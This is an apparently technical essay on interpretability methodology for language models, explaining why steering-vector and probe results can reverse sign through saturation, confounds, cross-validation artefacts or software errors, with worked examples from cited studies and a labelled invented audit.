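A vector can fail a negation test because the score is close to its limit. If a model gives an answer with probability 0.95, adding 2 to its log-odds raises the probability to 0.99, while subtracting 2 lowers it to 0.72. The two shifts in log-odds are the same size, but the rise in probability is easy to miss. Measuring log-odds or logits instead of probabilities avoids this problem.

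If steering damages the text in general, the score moves in the same direction whether the vector is added or subtracted. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* steered two models to change the share of "social" events, such as new alliances or conflicts, in their stories. In a pilot with 30 stories per condition, moderately strong steering of Gemma-4-31B lowered this share by 11.7 percentage points when the vector was added and by 13.9 points when it was subtracted. Most of these stories had degenerated. At the two highest strengths, every steered story was degenerate and contained no events. Stories without events scored zero, so adding and subtracting the vector lowered the share by the same amount.

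Curvature can also outweigh the slope without visible damage. In the fact-checking test by Luo and colleagues, adding the vector should have raised Gemma-3-27B's score but lowered it by 0.134. Subtracting the vector also lowered the score, as intended, so an experimenter who tried only subtraction would have reported a success. On the same items, Qwen3-14B's score changed by +0.366 with addition and −0.899 with subtraction, which gives a reversing part of 0.632 and a common part of −0.267. Repeating the test at lower strengths helps because halving c halves the reversing part but quarters the common part.

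Some negation tests also require the reversed effect to be large. For pairs of source and target prompts, Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, added vectors at up to eight places in a model to move its output on the source prompt toward its output on the target prompt. The reverse test subtracted the same vectors on the target prompt. It required the resulting output to be at least twice as far from the original target output as from the source output. For a single score, this means moving at least two thirds of the way back to the source.

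All 48 refusal runs failed this test, even though the score rose with every increase in strength in every run. The refusal interventions also missed their targets in the forward direction, so they probably failed because the effect is small, not because it works in only one direction. For multiple-choice questions, 44 of 48 runs passed when the vectors came from the test pair itself, and none passed with vectors averaged over other pairs. The 44 passes are less impressive than they look, because subtracting a pair's own difference partly restores the source prompt's hidden state.

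### A significant effect from a random direction

A signed effect can be statistically significant even when the steering vector represents no concept. In the main story experiment of *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, with 100 stories per condition from OLMo-3.1-32B, adding the "social" vector raised the share of social events by 17.1 points and subtracting it lowered the share by 24.4. The study's one random direction lowered the share by 6.6 and 7.8 points, and these drops were also significant, with uncorrected p-values of 0.0072 and 0.0036.

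If someone had called this random vector an "unsociability" direction in advance, both results would have confirmed the prediction. The small p-values show that this vector changes the stories, but they don't show that its name is right. The study never subtracted the random vector, so its effect could include a part that reverses with the vector's sign, a part that is the same for both signs, or both. The real vector's effects were much larger and reversed clearly, but they weren't confined to social events. Adding it also lowered the share of events within characters' minds by 7.0 points and of events in the outside world by 9.8. A story event could belong to several categories, so a rise in one didn't force the others down.

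### A wrong user and a right user

Luo and colleagues made two prompts from each of 64 facts, one with a user who was wrong and one with a user who was right. They steered Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite with vectors they had fixed earlier. They scored each model once by comparing complete answer choices and once by comparing the length-adjusted probabilities of a correct and an incorrect continuation.

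When the user was wrong, the vector raised the correct answer's score in all four combinations of model and scoring method. Without the mirrored prompts, the vector would have appeared to succeed in all four. When the user was right, the score rose by 3.06 for Qwen's answer choices but fell in the other three combinations, by 0.13 for Qwen's continuations and by 0.29 and 0.13 for DeepSeek.

Suppose the vector pushes the score by t towards the truth and by o against the user, and that t and o are the same whether the user is right or wrong. The score then changes by t + o when the user is wrong and by t − o when the user is right. In one of the DeepSeek tests, the changes were +0.313 and −0.292, so t ≈ 0.01 and o ≈ 0.30. For Qwen's continuations, the changes were +0.160 and −0.125, so t ≈ 0.02 and o ≈ 0.14. In both cases, the vector almost entirely pushed against the user.

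Even Qwen's success on answer choices had little practical effect. With wrong users, the number of correct choices went from 51 to 50 out of 64, and with right users it stayed at 63. The score gain beat random control directions, but not the two stricter families of controls at the study's 1 percent threshold.

A follow-up tested the models' free-form answers. Three people rated the responses of up to 64 tokens. The vector had to make a model state the correct fact more often when the user was wrong, without lowering that rate by more than 10 percentage points when the user was right. DeepSeek met both criteria. It stated the correct fact in 11 more of the 64 cases where the user was wrong, and in two more where the user was right. Qwen did so in only one more case where the user was wrong, which could be chance, and its count didn't change when the user was right.

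The vector's effect on DeepSeek therefore looked like opposition in the scores and like factual correction in the human ratings. Both can be true, because a vector can make a fixed wrong answer relatively more likely while the model still writes the correct fact. The ratings are closer to ordinary use, and the raters agreed in every case on whether a response was correct. But almost all responses reached the length limit, and a benefit on 64 facts doesn't show that the vector is a general truthfulness direction. Researchers should run the mirrored situation on the kind of output their claim is about.

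An automatic judge would have been a poor substitute for the human raters. When Luo and colleagues compared its labels with the raters', the average F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) was 0.56, below the minimum of 0.80 they had set.

### A vector that favoured an answer label

Mirrored situations can also test claims that steering repairs a model's reasoning. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Llama-3.2-1B had to decide whether a statement followed from a premise ("entailment") or conflicted with it ("contradiction"). The model always answered "entailment", both when this was correct (if Alice is a friend of Bob, then Bob is a friend of Alice) and when it was wrong (if Alice is married to Bob, then Alice is married to herself).

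The study's vector was the difference in means between correct and incorrect answers. Because the model was right only when the correct label was "entailment", this difference also separated the two labels. The study's term for this is the label-outcome confound, which can arise whenever a model's errors all fall in one class. Adding the vector should have favoured "entailment" according to the study's formula, but it made the model answer "contradiction", so the way the vector was built didn't predict the direction of its effect.

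Adding the vector only to contradiction problems brought accuracy on them to 100 percent. To find out whether this was a repair, the study used a cross-rule transfer test:

1. Find rules on which the unsteered model is at least 95 percent accurate and which use the same answer labels.
2. Add the vector to every problem of these kinds.
3. Count the answers that become wrong, and check whether they are all the label that the vector favours.

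Adding the vector reduced accuracy on 500 entailment problems from 99.6 to 40.4 percent, and all 298 errors were false "contradiction" answers. A vector that repaired the reasoning should have left the correct answers unchanged. Negating the vector would not have revealed this problem, because a vector that favours one label when added should favour the other when subtracted.

Two further experiments support the same explanation. When Llama wrote out its reasoning before giving a label, adding the vector only at the final label gave the full 100 percent on contradiction problems, while adding it only during the reasoning gave 0 percent. On three other reasoning benchmarks, steering gave exactly the same accuracy as adding a constant to the label's logit. A vector built from shuffled labels also scored 100 percent on the contradiction problems, as would be expected from retained alignment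 if that vector happened to point the same way.

The results at different steering strengths are harder to reconcile with this account. The study states that no strength restored the contradictions without damaging correct entailment answers. But in its results, accuracy on the original benchmark is 100 percent at strengths of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and falls to 68 percent at the chosen strength of 1.5. According to the description, these results come from steering every problem. If so, weaker steering worked on both kinds of problem, and the transfer test needs to be repeated at those strengths.

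### The valence flip test

*Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) reversed the situation to test whether three models respond to emotional valence (good or bad news) or only to the topic. Each of 100 prompt sets had a good, a bad and a neutral version, such as being accepted into a PhD program, being rejected from it, and receiving an email about it. The score was the average log probability of words such as "congratulations" minus that of words such as "sorry" and "noted". A set counted as a flip if the good version scored above the neutral one and the bad version scored below it.

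The flip rates were 69, 80 and 85 percent. Venkatesh compares them with a chance level of 50 percent, but that baseline is too high. If each version were independently as likely to score above the neutral one as below it, both would move in the right direction only 25 percent of the time. A model that responded only to the topic would give the good and bad versions the same score, so its flip rate would be zero. Chance would be 50 percent only if the two versions always moved in opposite directions and which one rose was random.

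The corrected baseline makes the rates look even better, but the test adds little to simpler measurements that Venkatesh also reports.

| Model | Good news above neutral | Bad news below neutral | Expected flips if independent | Observed flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 79% | 88% | 70% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 92% | 86% | 79% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 95% | 85% | 85% |

The expected rate is the product of the two preceding percentages, and it matches the observed rate almost exactly. The first two columns are enough to rule out a response to topic alone, because their percentages add up to between 167 and 184. If the good and bad versions always had the same score, the sum couldn't be more than 100.

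Neither measurement rules out a response to single words such as "accepted" and "rejected". A better mirrored case would be "The committee rejected the complaint against me", which reports good news with a negative word. Most of the scoring words on the negative side, including "okay", "fine" and "received", are also neutral, so a low score may mean a bland reply rather than a sad one.

Venkatesh also steered 50 neutral prompts with a good-news direction. The direction worked both ways overall, but less reliably when subtracted. Adding it raised the score on 92 to 100 percent of the prompts, depending on the model. Subtracting it lowered the score on 84 percent in the larger Qwen model, 82 percent in the smaller one and 70 percent in Llama.

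### Examples that steer backwards

An average effect can be positive even when many individual examples move in the wrong direction. If the effects are normally distributed, 16 percent are negative when the mean equals the standard deviation, and 31 percent are negative when the mean is half the standard deviation.

Braun calls such examples anti-steerable and measured how common they were in 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour, using Llama 2 7B. Anti-steerable examples were less common when the pair differences used to build the vector pointed in similar directions, and when the positive and negative training examples separated clearly along the vector. Braun also summarises earlier work by Daniel Tan and colleagues, which found that a preference for particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B", explained part of the problem.

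A token preference can produce backwards examples even when the vector also contains the right concept. Suppose the vector adds t to the score of the intended answer and r to the score of any answer labelled "A". If the intended answer is "A" in half the questions and "B" in the other half, the effect is t + r in the first half and t − r in the second. The average effect, t, is positive, but if r is larger than t, the vector steers backwards on every question whose intended answer is "B". Such a dataset already contains mirrored situations, so reporting the results separately for each answer label reveals the backwards steering.

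Braun also scores each dataset by the slope of a line fitted to the average effect at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. Because the strengths are symmetric around zero, any part of the effect that is the same at positive and negative strengths cancels out of the slope. A vector could therefore damage the model at both extremes and still get a good score, so a reader needs the individual effects and the full curve as well as the slope.

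An example that doesn't respond to steering is different from one that responds backwards. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) calls about a quarter of its prompts "anti-steerable," which barely responded at ordinary strengths. Much stronger steering moved nearly all of these prompts but often made the text incoherent or off-topic. If an example responds backwards, stronger steering may only increase the error.

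Steering can also work backwards across a whole experiment. Zhang repeated a test on science and mathematics questions with eight different samples, using vectors averaged over training pairs. For each of three ways of choosing where to intervene, stronger steering consistently favoured the correct answer in four samples and consistently worked against it in the other four. In each training pair, the correct answer and a wrong option had swapped positions, so the averaged vector may have depended on which option letters were most common in the sample. Averaging the results over all eight samples could have made a strong but inconsistent effect look like no effect.

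## What a reversed sign means

A control can reverse a result because of a coding mistake, the control's arithmetic, chance, the way the researcher split the data, or what the direction tracks. Only the last concerns the language model. The checks below start with the one that takes the least effort, and each rules out a cause before the next begins.

1. Run the whole analysis on invented data in which one class clearly scores higher. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the software has swapped the labels or a sign.
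2. Score the examples used to fit the direction. If the ranking is already reversed there, the method left the sign open, and the researcher should set it from the training labels.
3. Run the control on the toy statements with g = 0, where the direction is purely truth. If the result inverts there, the control requires the inversion.
4. Draw at least 100 shuffles. If they average about 0.5, a single inverted shuffle is chance.
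5. If the average is clearly lower, or the real result is inverted, test on data that share no statements, pairs or topics with the training data. If the inversion disappears, the data split caused it.
6. Match the positive and negative test examples on each suspected confound. If the inversion disappears, that confound had changed sides between training and test.
7. Keep the test statements and reverse only the question or the meaning of the answers. If the ranking inverts only then, the direction tracks the wording.

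### Errors in the code and inversions that must happen

A support page for brain-imaging researchers, *Is there a sign problem with the decision values*, documents a software error of the first kind. The toolbox MVPA-Light can use a classifier from the library libsvm, which gives each example a signed score. In some installations, MVPA-Light reverses that sign. The predicted classes are still correct, so accuracy looks normal if the user requests only that. If the user also requests the AUROC, the toolbox computes both measures from the reversed scores, and both fall below 0.5.

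The page's test uses 100 random numbers for each class, with one class shifted up by one standard deviation. A correct analysis should give an accuracy of about 69 percent and an AUROC of about 0.76, while the faulty one gives about 31 percent and 0.24. Running a second type of classifier on the same numbers shows whether the fault is in the libsvm connection. The fix is to disable the line of code that negates the scores, but only in installations that fail the test.

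A label shuffle may not reveal this kind of error. Suppose a program treats whichever class comes first in the data as positive. Shuffling changes which class comes first about half the time, so about half of the shuffles have the wrong sign and their average score stays near 0.5.

The third check covers inversions described earlier, such as those caused by recoding the labels only for fitting or by swapping the names of two classes. Steering with a sign-randomised direction can also reverse an effect, because the direction retains some alignment with the original. None of these inversions is evidence for or against the concept.

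### One inverted shuffle and a hundred

If the training data have equal numbers of positive and negative examples, every shuffled labelling is as likely as its opposite, and switching to the opposite changes the AUROC on a fixed test set from A to 1 − A. Apart from ties, each shuffle therefore has a 1/2 probability of being inverted, with an AUROC below 0.5. The probability that all shuffles are inverted is 1/32 for five independent shuffles and 1/1,024 for ten.

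The average of the shuffled results is more informative than the count of inversions. With B shuffles, its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √B. In Zare's dementia test with REVE, the null mean of 0.517 was 1.6 standard errors above 0.5, which is unremarkable. An average of 0.44 with the same spread would be 5.7 standard errors below 0.5 and would need an explanation.

If shuffled labels consistently give reversed results, the training and test data usually depend on each other. *TDT permutation testing*, a question Rösler posted on a brain-imaging forum, describes such a case. Each participant had five scanner runs, with one image per run for each of two conditions. Rösler tried all 252 ways to give five of the ten images each label, training on four runs and testing on the fifth. The average accuracy was below chance.

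A likely cause is that these shuffles unbalance the runs. In 44 percent of the labellings, a given run has two images with the same label. When that run is the test set, the training data contain three images with that label and five with the other, which favours the wrong answer. A forum reply recommended shuffling only within runs, because images from the same run resemble one another. This leaves 32 labellings, or 16 different results, so p can't fall below 0.0625. The reply also advised against treating the low average as a new baseline for the real result, because subtracting it would neither remove the dependence nor account for the shape of the null distribution.

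A direction can also look inverted when it is fitted on one dataset and applied to another. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) trained probes to detect when a text contradicts what a language model has memorised, then applied them to claims that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had extracted from biographies with one altered year. The AUROCs were 0.22 at layer 8 and 0.18 at layer 11, and both confidence intervals were below the chance level of 0.5.

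However, random directions covered the same range. At one layer, 95 percent of them scored between 0.09 and 0.91 on a comparison of 108 claims with 62. The claims differed in only a few systematic ways, and almost any direction picked up some of that difference, with either sign. Regenerating the claims hardly changed a probe's AUROC, but a fixed direction gives a stable result whatever it represents, so this stability isn't evidence of a signal. The confidence interval covers only variation in the claims, so judging how unusual the probe is requires comparing it with random directions.

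### Why holding out examples can reverse a result

A simple cross-validation artefact can push accuracy below chance even when the predictor uses no hidden states. Suppose 200 statements are randomly labelled, 100 as true and 100 as false. Leave-one-out testing trains on 199 statements and tests on the remaining one, and the predictor always chooses the more common training label. When the test statement is labelled true, the training set has 99 true and 100 false labels, so the prediction is "false"; when it is labelled false, the prediction is "true". Accuracy is therefore 0 percent instead of the expected 50. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2018) credits this example to *A Study of Cross-Validation and Bootstrap for Accuracy Estimation and Model Selection* (Kohavi, 1995).

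Real classifiers can make the same error in milder form. If N labels are coded 0 and 1 and have average μ, removing a label y leaves an average of (μN − y)/(N − 1), so the training average is slightly lower when the test label is 1 than when it is 0. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, tested the effect on random features and labels. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights had an average AUROC of 0.23, because its predictions stay close to the training average. Random forests and nearest neighbours, which depend less on that average, scored 0.48. A predictor that ignored the features and returned the negative of the training average scored a perfect 1.

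The remedy is to remove a random training example whose label is the opposite of the test example's, so that every training set has the same proportion of labels. With this change, logistic regression on random data averaged about 0.5. On 49 real datasets, the median AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.81.

Balanced label counts don't remove every artefact, because holding out examples also shifts the class averages of the features. Suppose each class has n examples and the difference between the class averages of one feature is D. The researcher holds out k examples per class, and their difference is T. The difference in the remaining training data is

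(nD − kT)/(n − k).

If D is zero, the training difference always has the opposite sign to the test difference. Jamalabadi, Gais and colleagues showed in *Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience* (2016) that this dependence matters when samples are small and effects are weak. The distribution of cross-validated accuracies was then lopsided, with the most common values above chance and others far below it. They recommend p-values from randomisation tests instead of accuracies alone.

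Etzel (2016) illustrated the effect in a blog post with 12 examples per class, holding out four per class at a time. The training difference is then 1.5D − 0.5T. It has the same sign as T only if T lies between 0 and 3D, a narrow range when D is small. In the fold that Etzel plotted, the classifier labelled only one of the eight test examples correctly. Etzel interprets such results as poor performance, not as evidence that the classifier learned the distinction with the sign reversed.

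### Procedures that force the difference to zero

Some procedures, such as counterbalancing, make D exactly zero and so produce inversions more reliably than chance does. Görgen and colleagues describe a brain-scanning experiment with conditions A and B in four runs, two in the order AB and two in the order BA. Suppose the conditions have no effect, but the first measurement in each run is 10 and the second is 20. Both conditions average 15, so a t-test correctly finds no difference.

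Leave-one-run-out testing gives 0 percent accuracy on the same data. With one AB run held out, A averages 16.7 and B averages 13.3 in the remaining runs, so the classifier learns that high values mean A. In the held-out run, A is 10 and B is 20, so both predictions are wrong. The other three folds fail in the same way.

Görgen and colleagues find such faults by running the same analysis on the design variables. In their example, the analysis gave 100 percent accuracy on the condition itself, 50 percent on the run number and 0 percent on the position within the run, which identified position as the cause. Testing on two runs with opposite orders gave exactly 50 percent. Randomising the order gave 50 percent only on average, since accuracy was 0 percent in 3/8 of the possible designs, 75 percent in 4/8 and 100 percent in 1/8.

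A within-run label shuffle would also produce those randomised designs. The shuffles would average 50 percent and include many zeros, so the real 0 percent would not be significant in either direction. A null distribution centred on 50 percent therefore doesn't rule out a cross-validation artefact in the real result, because shuffling can remove the balance that caused the inversion.

Regressing out a confound can have a similar effect. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, predicted gender from the brain scans of 217 people while controlling for brain size. When they regressed brain size out of every feature using the whole dataset, many results fell significantly below chance. In simulations with 1,000 features and a confound perfectly correlated with the label, accuracy fell to 0 percent. The regression then makes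 the class averages of every feature identical across the whole dataset, so any difference between the classes in the training data is reversed in the test data. Estimating the regression on the training data alone and applying it to the test data removed the bias.

Snoek and colleagues also warn against matching classes by discarding examples. In a simulation chosen to show the problem clearly, discarding examples raised the classifier's accuracy from 0.589 to 0.801. The discarded examples were mostly hard. The classifier got 75 percent of them wrong, compared with 20 percent of the rest. A researcher who needs matched statements should write new ones where possible.

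Anti-learning datasets have this balance by design. The standard example is exclusive-or, in which the label is "true" when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Roadknight, Rattadilok and Aickelin (2020), in *Teaching Key Machine Learning Principles Using Anti-Learning Datasets*, used larger versions with all 256 combinations of eight inputs. A naive Bayes classifier, which considers each input separately, had 0 percent accuracy in leave-one-out tests. They point out that reversing its predictions would give 100 percent, but reversing any single trained classifier would not achieve this. In the complete exclusive-or data, each input is 1 equally often in both classes, so naive Bayes gives the classes equal probability and there is no prediction to reverse.

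### What carries over to language-model probes

The software error can also occur here, since any probe can return scores with the wrong sign. The shift in label proportions matters less because it affects the AUROC only when a researcher pools scores from many folds and the probe has an intercept, a constant that depends on the proportion of positive labels. With one fixed split, every test example gets the same intercept, so the ranking doesn't change. A difference-in-means score has no intercept.

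Splitting pairs between training and test is more dangerous. Yen's training data contained two versions of each question, one with a conflict and one without. A random split of rows often put one version in the training set and its near-copy, with the opposite label, in the test set. Held-out accuracy at layer 8 was 24.4 percent with this split and 56 percent when both versions were kept on the same side. Shuffling labels within pairs would still give the two versions opposite labels, so most shuffles should also score below chance under the faulty split.

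Topics can have the same effect without any pairs. Suppose ten statements mention India, five true and five false, and a random split puts all the true ones and three of the false ones in training. A probe that associates India with truth will get the two remaining statements wrong. Testing on countries that don't occur in training prevents this.

The problem with counterbalancing also applies to language models when researchers balance answer letters across prompt templates and then hold out one template at a time. Confound regression is a particular risk because hidden states have thousands of coordinates. If researchers regress text length out of every coordinate before splitting the data, they may create the inversion found in the brain scans.

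Negation creates an exclusive-or problem. Suppose the hidden state encodes only whether a statement links associated words, such as "Paris" and "France", and whether it contains "not". A statement is true when exactly one of these holds. Any linear probe that classifies three of the four combinations correctly must get the fourth wrong. A probe trained on only three combinations can therefore score 0 percent on the fourth, even if the code and labels are correct.

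### Confounds that change sides

If the sign is still reversed with a clean split, the next possibility is that a confound is related to the label differently in the test data than in the training data. Karlekar and colleagues created this situation deliberately, and the accuracy of their direction for grammatical number fell to 6 percent. In ordinary transfer tests, the researcher doesn't know the confound in advance and has to find it.

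Answer length is a plausible confound for directions that predict uncertainty. *U-Space* (2026) tested how well several supervised methods transferred between question datasets. On Qwen3.5, one version of the Feature-Gaps method, fitted on the SuperGPQA dataset, fell below chance on two other datasets after controlling for length. Length had therefore hidden a reversal in the rest of the score. A difference-in-means direction transferred more steadily, losing 1.4 to 4.1 percentage points of AUROC before the length control.

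Repeating a reversal in other models doesn't identify its cause. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (2026) tested how well features of language-model trajectories detect unusual inputs. The scores for toxic chat and hate speech were below chance, while those for jailbreaks and spam were above it. Across five models, the AUROC stayed on the same side of chance in 19 of 20 comparisons, so the reversals were evidently not accidents of one model. But the study used the same task contrasts for all five, and a confound in those contrasts could reverse the scores in every model.

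A better test isolates the suspected confound. *When Personalization Tricks Detectors* (2025) does this for detectors of machine-written text. Some of the features these detectors use reverse direction in texts that imitate a personal style. The paper's test sets keep the reversing feature but remove differences in meaning, domain and class. Six of seven detectors scored above 0.5 on these sets and became worse after transfer. The seventh, based on entropy, scored below 0.5 and improved. For a truth direction, a comparable set could contain only true statements of varying length. If the direction separates long statements from short ones, its ranking can reverse when the link between length and truth changes.

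If matching the confounds doesn't restore the ranking but returning to the original wording does, the direction tracks wording, and its response component r exceeds its concept component c.

A steering effect can also reverse even when the direction detects the concept correctly. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* counts a vector as inverted only if it separates the classes, has a large reversed effect, and changes the output steadily as steering strength increases. The last two conditions help exclude noise and general damage to the text. A vector that meets all three can still support a claim about detection.

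### Five reversed fits in ReplayLens

In one control in *ReplayLens*, every shuffle reversed the result. The control tests a small fitted model, called a writer, rather than a direction in a language model, but the diagnosis is the same. The writer sums records of earlier actions and their scores, and the sum determines which action an agent takes next. The main measure is positive when attaching scores to the right actions improves later choices.

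The effect was 0.025 with the real labels. The researchers then shuffled the action labels within each of 192 training blocks and refitted the writer five times, which gave effects of −0.106, −0.029, −0.044, −0.042 and −0.115. A second measure, based on agreement with the best available action, also reversed in all five fits.

The first checks found no obvious fault. Five fits with the real labels all gave positive effects, so the code doesn't reverse every result. The control doesn't require an inversion either, because with only four actions, at least a quarter of the labels would stay correct on average. If the control fits were independent, all five control results would reverse by chance with probability 1/32. But the fits share their training scores and evaluation data, and common features of those data could have pushed all five the same way.

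The training objective may also cause the reversed sign. The writer learns to predict each of a block's 48 scores from the other 47. Leaving out a high score lowers the average of the rest, as in the majority-class example, so each score is negatively linked to the average of the others. With real labels, the same action tends to get similar scores, which can outweigh this negative link. Shuffling within a block removes that similarity but keeps the block's total, so the negative link remains.

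This explanation has two gaps. The link applies equally to all 47 other scores, whatever their labels, so by itself it gives the writer no reason to prefer the worst action. The link is also negative overall only if the variance between block averages is less than 1/47, or about 2 percent, of the variance within blocks. Larger differences between blocks would make high scores predict other high scores.

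The study also shows that the objective can affect the sign. When the writer predicted each score in chronological order, using only earlier scores, all five fits with the real labels gave negative effects, averaging −0.008. Sorting the same records by action gave an effect of 0.021. The labels were correct both times, so a negative effect doesn't require wrong labels.

We can't tell from five fits whether the inversion comes from a chance pattern in their shared data or from a bias in the objective. Testing a hundred shuffled fits on new data would show whether it is systematic. Replacing the scores with independent random numbers would remove the fixed block totals. If the fits then averaged zero, those totals would be the likely cause of the inversion.

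The control also gives little support to the original effect. The real result is higher than all five shuffled ones, but with five shuffles the smallest possible p-value is 1/6. If the sign is ignored, the real effect is the weakest of the six.

### Choosing the sign afterwards

A researcher who reverses a direction whenever its AUROC, A, is below 0.5 reports the larger of A and 1 − A. An AUROC of 0.30, for example, becomes 0.70. If meaningless directions have AUROCs normally distributed around 0.5 with standard deviation σ, the reported values average about 0.5 + 0.8σ, and an ordinary one-sided 5 percent threshold produces false positives 10 percent of the time.

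The problem grows when the researcher chooses a sign separately for each dataset. With ten independent test sets and σ = 0.08, meaningless directions would have an average reported AUROC of 0.564. The standard deviation of this average is only 0.015, so the average would appear to be more than four standard deviations above chance.

The comparison is fair if every shuffle gets the same freedom. For one test set, the p-value becomes

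p = (1 + number of shuffles with |A_b − 0.5| ≥ |A − 0.5|)/(B + 1),

where A_b is the AUROC of shuffle b. Yen used this rule for random directions and also corrected for testing 21 layers. If the researcher chooses a sign for each layer or dataset, every shuffle must repeat those choices. Setting the sign on the training data avoids the problem.

A valid two-sided p-value doesn't justify the direction's original name. For example, reversing a truth direction only for negated statements corrects its errors on them by using their polarity, but doesn't produce a single direction that works for both affirmative and negated statements.

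### An invented audit

Suppose a researcher fits a truth direction to 200 pairs of statements and tests it on 100 pairs about other topics. Each pair contains a true and a false statement, followed by a question and the model's answer. The researcher fixes the layer and the sign before the test, and the software passes the check on invented data.

The AUROC is 0.84. The first label shuffle, which reverses random training pairs and refits the direction, gives 0.37, but a single shuffle means little by itself. Over 999 shuffles the average is 0.498 and the standard deviation is 0.11, so the null distribution is centred near 0.5. Six shuffles reach at least 0.84, which gives p = 7/1,000.

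The derangement matches each true statement with a false statement from a different pair. The true statement scores higher in 93 percent of the original pairs and 84 percent of the mismatched ones. Sharing a topic makes the comparison easier, but the direction usually separates true from false statements across topics too.

The researcher then asks whether each statement is false. The model follows the new question well, but the direction's AUROC falls to 0.31. Under the equal-variance model, c is 0.35 and r is 1.05. If using neutral letters as answers removed r, the expected AUROC would be 0.60. A test with such letters gives 0.61, so the direction mostly follows the answer word. Reversing the direction's sign and reporting 0.69 for the negated question would hide this.

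The first row of the table shows this audit's result, and the other rows show results it could have had instead. "Own" is the percentage of true statements that score above their own false partner, and "other" is the percentage that score above a false statement from another topic. The model follows the negated question unless otherwise noted in the table.

| AUROC | Shuffles: average and p | Derangement: own / other | AUROC, negated question | Strongest claim |
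|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0.50, p = 0.007 | 93 / 84 | 0.31 | The direction depends on the labels but mostly follows the answer word |
| 0.84 | 0.50, p = 0.007 | 93 / 84 | 0.80 | The direction ranks statements by truth across these topics and both questions |
| 0.84 | 0.50, p = 0.007 | 93 / 84 | 0.80, but the model ignores the negation | The direction depends on the labels; the answer word could still explain it |
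| 0.60 | 0.50, p = 0.18 (0.004 for accuracy on own pairs) | 90 / 60 | 0.58 | The direction separates the labels within a topic; the data don't show that it does so across topics |
| 0.55 | 0.50, p = 0.33 | 56 / 55 | 0.53 | The test found no association, though a weak one could exist |
| 0.84 | 0.38, p = 0.001 | 93 / 84 | 0.80 | None until the researcher explains why the shuffles invert |
| 0.16 | 0.50, two-sided p = 0.014 | 7 / 16 | 0.69 | The direction separates the labels in reverse; a label error, the data split or a confound could be responsible |
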